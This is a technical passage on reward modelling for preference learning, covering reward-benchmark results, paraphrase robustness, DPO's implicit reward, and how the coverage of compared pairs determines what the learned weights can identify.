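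One of those models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has the highest average score, 84.1%, in the main results of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come from real conversations. In all but one category, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The model scored 98.4% at picking the on-topic response, 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factual accuracy and 77.6% on mathematics. Its lowest score, 66.3%, was on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". If the three comparisons within a prompt were independent, a model would need 87% accuracy on each to score 66.3%, so this result is better than it looks beside scores on pairs. In the factual accuracy category, a response was labelled accurate only if two language models agreed that it was, so a response with an error that both missed is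 labelled accurate.

*FormalRewardBench* (2026) applies the idea to formal proofs, with 250 pairs and five kinds of planted error. When models judged each proof separately, Claude Opus 4.5 had 78% accuracy on proofs with Python code inserted but 52% on wrong proofs that differed minimally from correct ones. GPT-5.2 had 52% and 40% on the same two kinds of error. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a smaller specialized judge, had 94% on the Python errors but only 20% on wrong proofs with a justification in ordinary language. Each figure rests on about 50 pairs, so a gap of 10 points could be chance, and both large models have since been replaced by newer ones. Still, the spread is large enough to suggest that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which errors it will catch.

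### Same meaning, different words

A reward model should also prefer the same response when both responses in a pair are reworded. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) added a linear head to six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them as reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat comparisons. The reward models were right on 75.2% of held-out pairs. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased every response or translated it into French or Spanish, accuracy fell to 66.5%, although the changes did not affect which response was better. Some of that drop may come from small models handling French and Spanish less well than English.

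One category in RewardBench 2 covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. A model that strongly favours "red" over "green" therefore loses points. The leading Skywork model scored 81.2 in this category, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored 90.6 despite a lower overall average of 80.5. A model that is good at spotting errors evidently isn't always good at ignoring differences that shouldn't matter.

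### Where a trained model still contradicts its labels

Accuracy figures leave open which properties of a response the score depends on. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimate this with a regression. They used Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and two versions of a small open-source reward model from OpenAssistant, one from before training on that dataset and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what training was meant to instil. The other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The regression is

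$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} b_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, and b_τ is the number of reward points that go with the feature. The constant α_i belongs to the prompt of pair i, so it also absorbs the constant that comparisons leave free.

Before training on the dataset, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model means an 89% chance of being preferred to the harmful text. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These numbers depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when another language model assigned them. A coefficient near zero would also be ambiguous, because a reward model may detect a feature but give it no weight.

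Training raised the reward model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74% of pairs. The model still scored the rejected response higher on the other 26%, even though it had trained on those pairs.

| When the reward model agreed with the human label | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
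| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Never | 18% | 34% |

On the pairs that the reward model never got right, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human label about two thirds of the time. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates cover only the rest. Many of these labels may be mistakes or near coin-flips. Revel and colleagues lean partly towards this explanation, since they often couldn't tell the two responses apart themselves, and contradictions were more common when the rejected response looked good or the chosen one looked bad. But two language models trained on similar text could also both miss something the raters noticed, and these figures can't distinguish the two explanations. A rate of 74% may leave little room for improvement, since the labellers behind GPT-3's reward model agreed with each other about that often.

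Revel and colleagues also had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Among the pairs that kept their helpfulness and harmlessness labels, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new contradiction rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but they are a fault because the meaning had not changed.

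### The reward implied by a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the policy that is optimal under the standard objective,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where π_ref is the policy before training, β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

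$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. The remaining term is the implicit reward, a scaled log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities. Any policy defines an implicit reward, and DPO adjusts the policy so that its implicit reward fits the comparisons.

Small rewards correspond to large changes in probability. With β = 0.1, a 75% win probability needs a reward difference of 1.10, so the two log-ratios must differ by 11. The policy has to multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 60,000. Spread evenly over a chosen response of 100 tokens, that factor makes each token about 12% more likely.

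A linear head receives only the last hidden state, whereas the implicit reward adds up contributions from every token. In principle it can separate two responses that a linear head would have to score the same. Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that it often generalizes worse, and the simplest case shows why. Suppose every response is a single token, and the hidden states are frozen. The policy gives token y a probability proportional to e raised to the power U_y · h, where h is the hidden state for the prompt and U_y is a list of weights belonging to that token. For a comparison,

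$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)} = (U_{y^+} - U_{y^-})\cdot h$$

In an implicit reward model, training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" changes only the weights for those two tokens. If "sure" and "never" don't appear in the training data, their weights don't change, and the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens however long training lasts. A linear head uses the same weights for all responses, so if the hidden state after "sure" resembles the one after "yes", training that raises the reward for "yes" also raises the reward for "sure".

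With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The implicit reward and a separate reward model both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. This is likely because different ways of agreeing compete for probability at the same places in a sentence, so training that raises the probability of one can lower that of the others.

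| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

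The third row is an exception to the pattern, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. This exception may explain an apparent conflict with RM-Bench, where DPO models beat ordinary reward models trained on the same data by 2.0 to 5.3 points on all four datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. Most of that benchmark is mathematics, code and safety problems, while the training data came largely from conversations and question-and-answer sites. When Liu and colleagues left out the reference probabilities, the DPO models fell behind on all four datasets.

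A policy's implicit reward can identify good responses that the policy almost never produces. This is evidence against another popular explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, that a policy must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, although the policy never produced a valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises that probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 rises by 0.46,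 but the policy will still almost never produce the route.

Which method is better also depends on what each model can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the final policies under unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour, training on a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well. The medicine example fits this second case. A reward model that gives 5 ml and 50 ml the same reward cannot teach the policy to prefer one dose, while DPO can directly make "5" more likely than "50". When both models are limited, either method can do better.

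Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. DPO did better than the competing method when they froze all of the reward model except the head and the last block of layers, but worse when they gave the competing method a perfect reward model and froze the first half of the policy. GPT-2 is a very old model, so these results illustrate the theory more than they establish what happens in current systems.

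With limited data, a separate reward model has the easier job. It needs only the value of a finished response, whereas a policy has to encode, at every token, how well the response is likely to turn out from there. In a two-token task where only k of d features matter, Shi and colleagues show that after n comparisons the reward model's error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}$$

while DPO's is at least of order d/n. Leaving out constants, with d = 4,096, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these come to 0.09 and 0.41. DPO's bound shrinks faster, though, and by around 200,000 comparisons the formulas no longer show any advantage for the reward model. The reward model also reaches its rate only with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and no such theory-made task, separate reward learning pulled ahead as the data shrank.

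### Asking people for more than a choice

When a feature is missing from a robot's list, a person can demonstrate it. In the 2022 method of Bobu and colleagues, the person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well off to the side. The method relies on the feature decreasing steadily along the way, so ten recorded positions give 45 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the same logistic loss that reward models use, and the robot adds it to the list. Bobu and colleagues found that this took less human input than having a network learn the whole reward from demonstrations of the task, and that the resulting rewards generalized better. That makes sense because each feature demonstration isolates one feature, while a demonstration of the full task mixes everything the person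 cares about.

The driving study by Katz and colleagues needed no special demonstrations, because it used the same comparisons to set the weights and to train the extra feature. People have less to do, but each choice they make has to help determine both what the feature is and how much it matters. Both methods can add only features that the robot can compute from its existing measurements.

Raters can also say which difference decided their choice. In the egg example, one comparison moved the weight on length twice as far as the weight on giving a time, because the responses differed more in length. If the rater adds that the missing time was the reason, the developer can leave the weight on length unchanged. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. Picking the decisive feature from a list of 30, like the one for simulated jets, could add up to 4.9 bits more.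 The gain would be smaller if some reasons were much more common than others, or if people were wrong about their own reasons. A rater's reason may also be missing from the list, so raters need a way to answer in their own words.

### Running the code and looking things up

RM-Bench used unit tests to decide which programs were correct. None of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues compared got above 66.6% on the code pairs by reading the programs. A reward model that also received the test results could get every pair right, but only because the same tests define the right answer. For a new prompt, someone has to write the tests first, and weak tests will pass some broken programs.

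Running a self-contained program does a calculation that the encoder doesn't do reliably, and the result is a feature that a linear head can use. Strictly, this adds no information, because the program's text already determines its output. Similarly, a response's text determines whether it follows the instruction to avoid the letter u, which a single line of code can check. Language models receive text as tokens, which are usually longer than one letter, and this probably makes such rules harder for a reward model than they look. Test cases, though, can add new information if they specify requirements that the prompt left out.

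A retrieved document can supply facts that can't be computed from the prompt and response, such as the weight in a child's medical record. But the record is the same whichever dose a response recommends. With a linear head, a feature that depends only on the record adds the same amount to the reward of both responses, so it cancels when they are compared, as a feature of the prompt does. The record can affect the comparison only if the encoder combines it with the dose into a feature such as "dose suits this weight".

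Models don't always make that connection. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated long responses one at a time and scored 64.9 on reasoning tasks but 19.3 on retrieval-augmented generation, where a response should draw on documents supplied with the question. It did about as badly on ordinary questions, at 20.3, so the documents may not be the source of the difficulty, but its score was low even with them available.

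### Writing an analysis before scoring

A reward model can write out an analysis of the response before it gives a verdict. Call the analysis z, and let V be whatever the verdict should depend on, such as whether a dose is right. The model produces z from the prompt and response alone, so

$$I(V;\,x,y,z) = I(V;\,x,y)$$

and the analysis adds no information about V to the text. It can still add information to the features. The hidden state at the end of an analysis that works out the correct dose may record clearly that the response got it wrong, when the state at the end of the response alone did not. Knowledge stored in the model's parameters helps here, because the model can apply it one step at a time.

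If this is right, writing before judging should help most where the text contains everything needed to find the error. The RM-Bench scores collected by Chen and colleagues fit that prediction. On mathematics, seven earlier models that write before judging average 74.1%, and four that output only a score average 60.5%. On code, the averages are 60.7% and 52.3%. On chat, where the errors are false facts, they are 63.7% and 61.5%. The models that output only a score are mostly older and have different base models, which probably explains some of the gap in mathematics.

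RewardBench 2 results show a similar split. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, reached 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the leading Skywork model, which only outputs a score. But Gemini picked the on-topic response 80.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% for Skywork, and its average was almost 5 points lower.

How developers train the analysis greatly affects a model's score. Six of the models that Chen and colleagues compare start from the same base, Qwen3-8B, but score between 66.2% and 76.1% on RM-Bench. RightDiff, which scores highest of the six, lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both responses and picks the better one. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asks for them in the prompt.

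To train it, Chen and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, write analyses for about 109,000 comparisons. They kept an analysis only if it picked the same winner as the original label and if its quotations really appeared in the responses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the smaller model according to

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matched pairs}} s$$

where R_out is 1 for the right winner and 0 otherwise, K is the number of points in the reference analysis, and s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a point in the model's analysis matches one in the reference. Suppose the reference has four points, and the model names the right winner and matches three of them with scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. Its reward is 2.5/4, or 0.63. If it had named the wrong winner, it would get nothing. Each point can match only one reference point, and here only the model's first four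 would count, so neither a vague remark nor a list of 20 guesses pays off.

This training does add new information, as guidance about which differences should count, but much of that guidance comes from the larger model and from a rule its developers wrote. Although Chen and colleagues describe the reference points as human-verified, the filter checks the verdict and the quotations, so an analysis that reached the right verdict for a bad reason could pass.

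The overall gain is also modest. RightDiff leads the comparison on RM-Bench by 1.7 points, but on the original RewardBench it scored 86.1%, below the 90.4% of ArmoRM, an older model that only outputs a score. RightDiff reads both responses together and picks a winner instead of giving each a reward, so its verdicts need not fit a single scale. Chen and colleagues train a policy by using these verdicts as preference labels for DPO, which fits them with an implicit reward that puts every response to a prompt on one scale.

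## Which comparisons determine which rewards

Even when a reward model's features capture everything that raters care about, the model learns only from the pairs that raters compared. With a linear head, the reward is w · φ(x, y), where w is the list of weights. For comparison i, write Δᵢ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The average training loss over n comparisons is

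$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_i)$$

The features enter only through these differences, so two datasets with the same differences lead to the same weights, even if one compares terrible responses and the other excellent ones.

Suppose a direction u is orthogonal to every difference, so that u · Δᵢ = 0 for all i. Adding any multiple of u to the weights leaves every w · Δᵢ unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. Collecting more labels doesn't help if the differences between the new pairs are also orthogonal to u. This is true whether or not raters obey the Bradley-Terry model, because the loss depends on the weights only through the values w · Δᵢ.

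Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure feature coverage with the covariance matrix of the differences:

$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top, \qquad u^\top\Sigma_D\,u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot\Delta_i)^2$$

The matrix has one row and one column per feature. For a direction u of length 1, the second formula gives the average squared difference between compared responses along u, which is the coverage of that direction. Coverage is zero exactly when no pair differs along u. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of Δᵢ but not the product, so a flipped label does not change coverage. Developers can therefore compute coverage before any rater sees a pair.

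The number of comparisons can greatly overstate coverage. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs, but all 36 feature differences are combinations of eight (each response minus the first one). A reward model with 4,096 features therefore needs at least 512 such rankings to cover every direction. Pairs within one feature cell have a difference of zero and add no coverage.

### Accuracy and length

Take a reward model with two features, accuracy (1 if the response is accurate) and length (1 if it is long), and a dataset of 1,000 pairs. In 990 of them, one response is accurate and long and the other is inaccurate and short, so the features rise together. In the other 10, an accurate short response meets an inaccurate long one, so the features move oppositely. The covariance is

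$$\Sigma_D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The coverage is 1.98 along (1, 1)/√2, where both features rise, and 0.02 along (1, −1)/√2, where one rises and the other falls.

The curvature of the loss determines how precisely the labels fix each direction. Each comparison adds p(1 − p)ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ to that curvature, where p is the predicted win probability. Near zero weights, p is one half and p(1 − p) is a quarter. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is then

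$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000\times 1.98/4}} = 0.045 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000\times 0.02/4}} = 0.45$$

for the first and second direction. The dataset fixes the sum of the two weights ten times more precisely than their difference, and the difference is what decides between an accurate short answer and an inaccurate long one. The reward gap between those two answers has a standard error of 0.63, which is 0.45 times √2. If the 10 labels split evenly, the 95% interval for the gap allows any win probability from 22% to 78%. For an accurate long answer against an inaccurate short one, an even split of the 990 labels would narrow the interval to between 47% and 53%.

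Without the 10 pairs, only the sum of the weights matters to the loss. All of these weights fit the 990 pairs equally well:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Accurate long beats inaccurate short | Accurate short beats inaccurate long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

Training still returns one set of weights. Each gradient step moves the weights along a feature difference, so training that starts from zero ends at equal weights and predicts 50% in the last column. A small penalty on large weights has the same effect. The 50% comes from the training procedure, not from the raters' labels. If the developer had coded a long response as 2 instead of 1, the same procedure would have predicted 35% from the same labels.

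Coverage also doesn't measure how informative each label is. When the favoured response wins 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the comparison adds about 1/25 as much curvature as a 50/50 comparison with the same feature difference. A dataset full of obviously bad rejected responses therefore determines the weights less precisely than its covariance suggests.

### What a complete set of comparisons determines

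At the other extreme, suppose raters compare every possible pair, each so often that the win probabilities are known exactly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note that each probability corresponds to a specific reward difference, so together they determine every score up to one additive constant.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work this out for tasks that take many steps. There, the score of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is its return, the sum of the rewards at each step with later rewards discounted. Comparisons of whole trajectories determine the returns up to a constant but leave the rewards of individual steps partly free. With discount rate γ and any function Φ of the state that has the same value in every starting state, the change

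$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

adds the same constant to every return, because each step's γΦ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s). A robot could earn extra points for entering a room and lose them again on leaving. This freedom does no harm if the policy stays in the same environment, since the best policy is the same. Comparisons of all possible fragments, including single steps, remove it.

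Skalse and colleagues also point out that raters who sometimes pick the worse option reveal more than raters who never do. Suppose A beats B and B beats C every time. Those results don't settle whether a policy should choose B or a coin-flip between A and C. If A instead beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds put B's return 0.41 above C's and A's 2.60 above C's. The coin-flip then averages 1.30 above C, which is better than B. This conclusion depends heavily on raters' mistakes following the logistic curve, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If the mistakes don't follow it, the win probabilities may not correspond to any set of returns.

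Their results also require unlimited data on every pair, and they leave restricted sets of comparisons to future work. If a model has a separate score for each response, the comparisons have to link all the responses, directly or through other responses. For example, if raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare either of the first two with either of the last two, the data can't determine how far apart the two pairs' scores are. Lang and colleagues show that raters who see only part of what happened can leave further ambiguity.

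Features can bridge such gaps only if their differences are varied enough. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for comparisons to determine a model with a separate score for each item plus the effects of many features, of which at most k matter. First, the comparisons must link all items. The second requirement concerns a table of feature differences with one column per feature. After removing whatever the separate scores could explain, no column in any group of 2k may be a weighted sum of the others in that group. The number is 2k because two rival explanations with k features each can involve 2k features in total. The limit on how many features matter allows the model to have more features than there are comparisons, which would otherwise always leave some combinations of effects undetermined.

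A reward model has no separate scores, so only the condition on columns remains. Without the 10 opposite pairs, the accuracy and length columns are identical, and the condition fails even if only one of the two features matters. A reward based only on accuracy then fits the labels as well as one based only on length.

### An error bound that depends on coverage

Real datasets fall between these extremes: most directions have some coverage, and some have very little. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

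$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

The weight vector ŵ minimizes the training loss, and w* is the true weight vector. Both have length at most B. The number of features is d, the number of comparisons is n, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The constant γ, no longer a discount rate, is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take given B and the size of the features. The matrix I is the identity, λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible when some direction has no coverage, and C is a fixed constant.

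The subscript on the left changes how the bound counts errors. Leaving λ aside, it stands for

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w-w^*)\cdot\Delta_i\big)^2$$

which is the average squared error in the reward gaps of the training pairs. In the dataset with 10 opposite pairs, getting the sum of the two weights wrong by 1 gives an error of 0.995 on this measure. Getting their difference wrong by 1 gives only 0.1, because the mistake shows up in just 10 pairs out of 1,000.

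To bound the error on some other comparison with feature difference Δ, one multiplies by a factor for how well the data cover it:

$$|(\hat w - w^*)\cdot\Delta| \;\le\; \|\hat w-w^*\|_{\Sigma_D}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\Delta}$$

The factor is about 1 when an accurate long answer is compared with an inaccurate short one. It is 10 when an accurate short answer is compared with an inaccurate long one, and it grows without limit as the number of opposite pairs falls to zero.

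The bound is useful mainly for showing how these quantities interact, because the numbers it gives are very loose. With 4,096 features, feature vectors of length at most 1 and weights of length at most 2, γ is about 0.018. For 100,000 comparisons, a 5% chance of failure, C = 1 and negligible λ, the bound is about 11. This is uninformative, because the limits on length already keep the error from exceeding 8. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 13 million comparisons.

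The result also requires that the features are fixed and that some weights on them reproduce the true reward exactly. Zhu and colleagues extend it to nonlinear reward models that can represent the true reward, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove that term.

### Choosing a response under uncertainty

A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can do badly even when the bound holds, because it tends to pick responses whose estimated reward is too high. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses to one prompt. The features are (1, 1, 0) for A, (1, 0, 0) for B, (0, 0, 0) for C and (0, 1, 0) for D. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and D is the best. The third feature is 0 for all four responses, so its weight has no effect on their rewards. Of the n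 comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C.

C is better than B, but with a gap of 1 there is a 27% chance that B wins that single comparison. If it does, the only evidence about the first weight favours a positive value, and the loss keeps falling as the weight grows. Under the paper's limits on the weights it ends up near 1.4 when n is large. The estimated rewards are then about 1.5 for A, 1.4 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. The policy picks A and loses 1.0 compared with D. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss is at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B do nothing to reduce it. (The theorem itself claims only 0.1.)

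A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before it picks. For a single prompt, it chooses the response with the highest value of

$$(\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}})\cdot\hat w \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}})^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where φ is the response's feature vector, f is the right-hand side of the error bound, and φ_ref is a reference point. Take C as the reference and, to keep the arithmetic simple, subtract two standard errors. The gap between D and C is the second weight, which is also the gap between A and B. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B, its standard error is 0.02, so D scores about 0.06. The scores of A and B depend on one comparison with a standard error of at least 2, which puts both below −2. The method picks D.

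Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses, relative to the reference. The guarantee holds even if the data cover other responses poorly. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward lacks this guarantee, because a single badly overrated response can make it choose the wrong one.

The choice of reference point can change which answer the method picks. In the accuracy and length example, suppose the 10 opposite pairs favour the accurate short answer by 0.8, with a standard error of 0.63. If the inaccurate long answer is the reference, the accurate short one scores 0.8 − 1.26, or about −0.5, so the method picks the inaccurate answer. It picks the accurate short answer if that is the reference. With so little evidence, the method stays close to the reference the developer chose. Zhu and colleagues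 suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which is sensible for coverage but could easily favour a common mistake.

The exact method doesn't work directly with a neural network, but they note that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy works similarly.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Because coverage doesn't depend on the labels, developers can improve it by choosing pairs before they pay raters. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair of responses with the largest coverage factor. After 990 pairs of one kind and 10 of the other, the next pair would be another accurate short answer and inaccurate long one, because that kind of pair has a factor of 10 and the other kind has a factor of 1.

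Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, plan the whole set of comparisons at once. Generating responses is cheap and labels are expensive, so they generate many responses per prompt and send only the most useful pairs to raters. They analyse DPO, which fits the policy's implicit reward to the labels. In the linear case the relevant covariance is Σ_D up to a constant factor. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one, under the standard objective, by an amount of order

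$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

where F measures how strongly a change of weights in each direction alters the policy's outputs, and tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. When F and Σ_D share the same main directions, the trace is the sum of each direction's sensitivity divided by its coverage. With a sensitivity of 1 in both directions, 1,000 comparisons of accuracy and length give:

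| Pairs where both rise | Opposite pairs | Standard error, first direction | Standard error, second direction | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 50.5 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.047 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 2.0 |

Replacing 90 pairs cuts the trace by a factor of nine and barely affects the first direction. If the policy were nine times as sensitive to the first direction as to the second, the best split would be 750 to 250 rather than even.

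Their lower bound has the same form, so on average over plausible true weights, no way of using the labels can do better by more than a constant factor. But F and Σ_D generally depend on the true weights, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues use the starting policy's weights instead, and the guarantee weakens the further the true weights are from these. In simulations, the resulting design did almost as well as the ideal one. Sampling responses from the starting policy did poorly, because likely responses weren't the most informative to compare.

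They also tested the method on real language models. With GPT-2 Large and film reviews, they chose 175 comparisons either by picking among 1,000 prompts or by picking one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both methods gave higher reward than an arbitrary selection did at the same distance from the starting policy. With Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, training on a chosen 50% or 60% of the pairs gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, than training on an arbitrary selection of the same size. The models are small and old and the baselines are easy to beat, so the gains may be smaller against a careful developer's usual choices.

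The theory assumes that some setting of the policy's weights matches the ideal policy exactly. It also assumes that, for any direction, every prompt's candidates include two that differ clearly along it. The second condition is hard to meet. If a language model's accurate answers are always long, its candidates never include a short accurate answer to compare with a long inaccurate one, so someone has to write or edit an answer to create that pair.

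A set of comparisons chosen to best estimate the weights on the wrong features can hide that the features are wrong. Suppose length is again the only feature, and raters prefer 40-word responses to 20- or 60-word ones. The most extreme pairs give the best estimate of a weight on length, so the most efficient design compares only 20-word responses with 60-word ones. Those comparisons can't reveal the preference for 40 words, but a less efficient design with some intermediate lengths would.

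### When no weights reproduce the true reward

Poor coverage can also magnify the effect of a missing feature. Suppose raters dislike curt answers, curtness isn't a feature, and the 10 accurate short answers in the dataset happen to be curt, which lowers their reward by 1. The squared effect averages only 0.01 over all 1,000 pairs. But those 10 pairs are the only evidence about the difference between the two weights, so the fitted difference is wrong by 1, and collecting more labels for each of them doesn't reduce the error. The model then predicts a 50% win probability for an accurate short answer that isn't curt, when the true probability is 73%. In general, an average squared effect ε that falls entirely on a share q of the pairs can produce an error of √(ε/q), which here is √(0.01/0.01) = 1.

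Han and colleagues' lower bound has no term for this kind of error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove upper bounds that include both approximation error and the geometry of the features. They study numerical ratings, which a developer can fit either directly or through differences between responses to the same prompt. They assume the true reward is a learnable function plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, for example because raters score every answer to easy questions higher. For linear models, leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the two squared errors are at most

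$$\text{direct: } \;\varepsilon+\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{differences: }\; \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}$$

where ε is the squared error of the best direct fit, N is the number of ratings, σ² is their noise and R limits their size. The numbers α₀ and α_C are larger when the coverage is more uneven, α₀ for the raw features and α_C for the features after subtracting each prompt's average. The number of directions in which responses to the same prompt differ is d_C.

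Taking differences within a prompt cancels the prompt's term ε but can make coverage worse, so neither differences nor direct ratings are always better. Suppose some prompts get only accurate short answers and others only inaccurate long ones. Direct ratings then give some information about accuracy versus length, mixed with any difference between the prompts, while differences within a prompt give none.

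Curtness, however, varies between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel. The labels then determine the weights that best fit the pairs in the dataset, which may be wrong for other pairs. Undetermined directions stay undetermined whether or not the feature cancels.

### Reweighting old comparisons for new outputs

As training changes the policy, its outputs drift away from those that raters compared, and the best-fitting weights may change too. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but multiply the loss of each one by

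$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, and the probabilities are those of the current and the starting policy. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce count for more. No rater has to label anything new.

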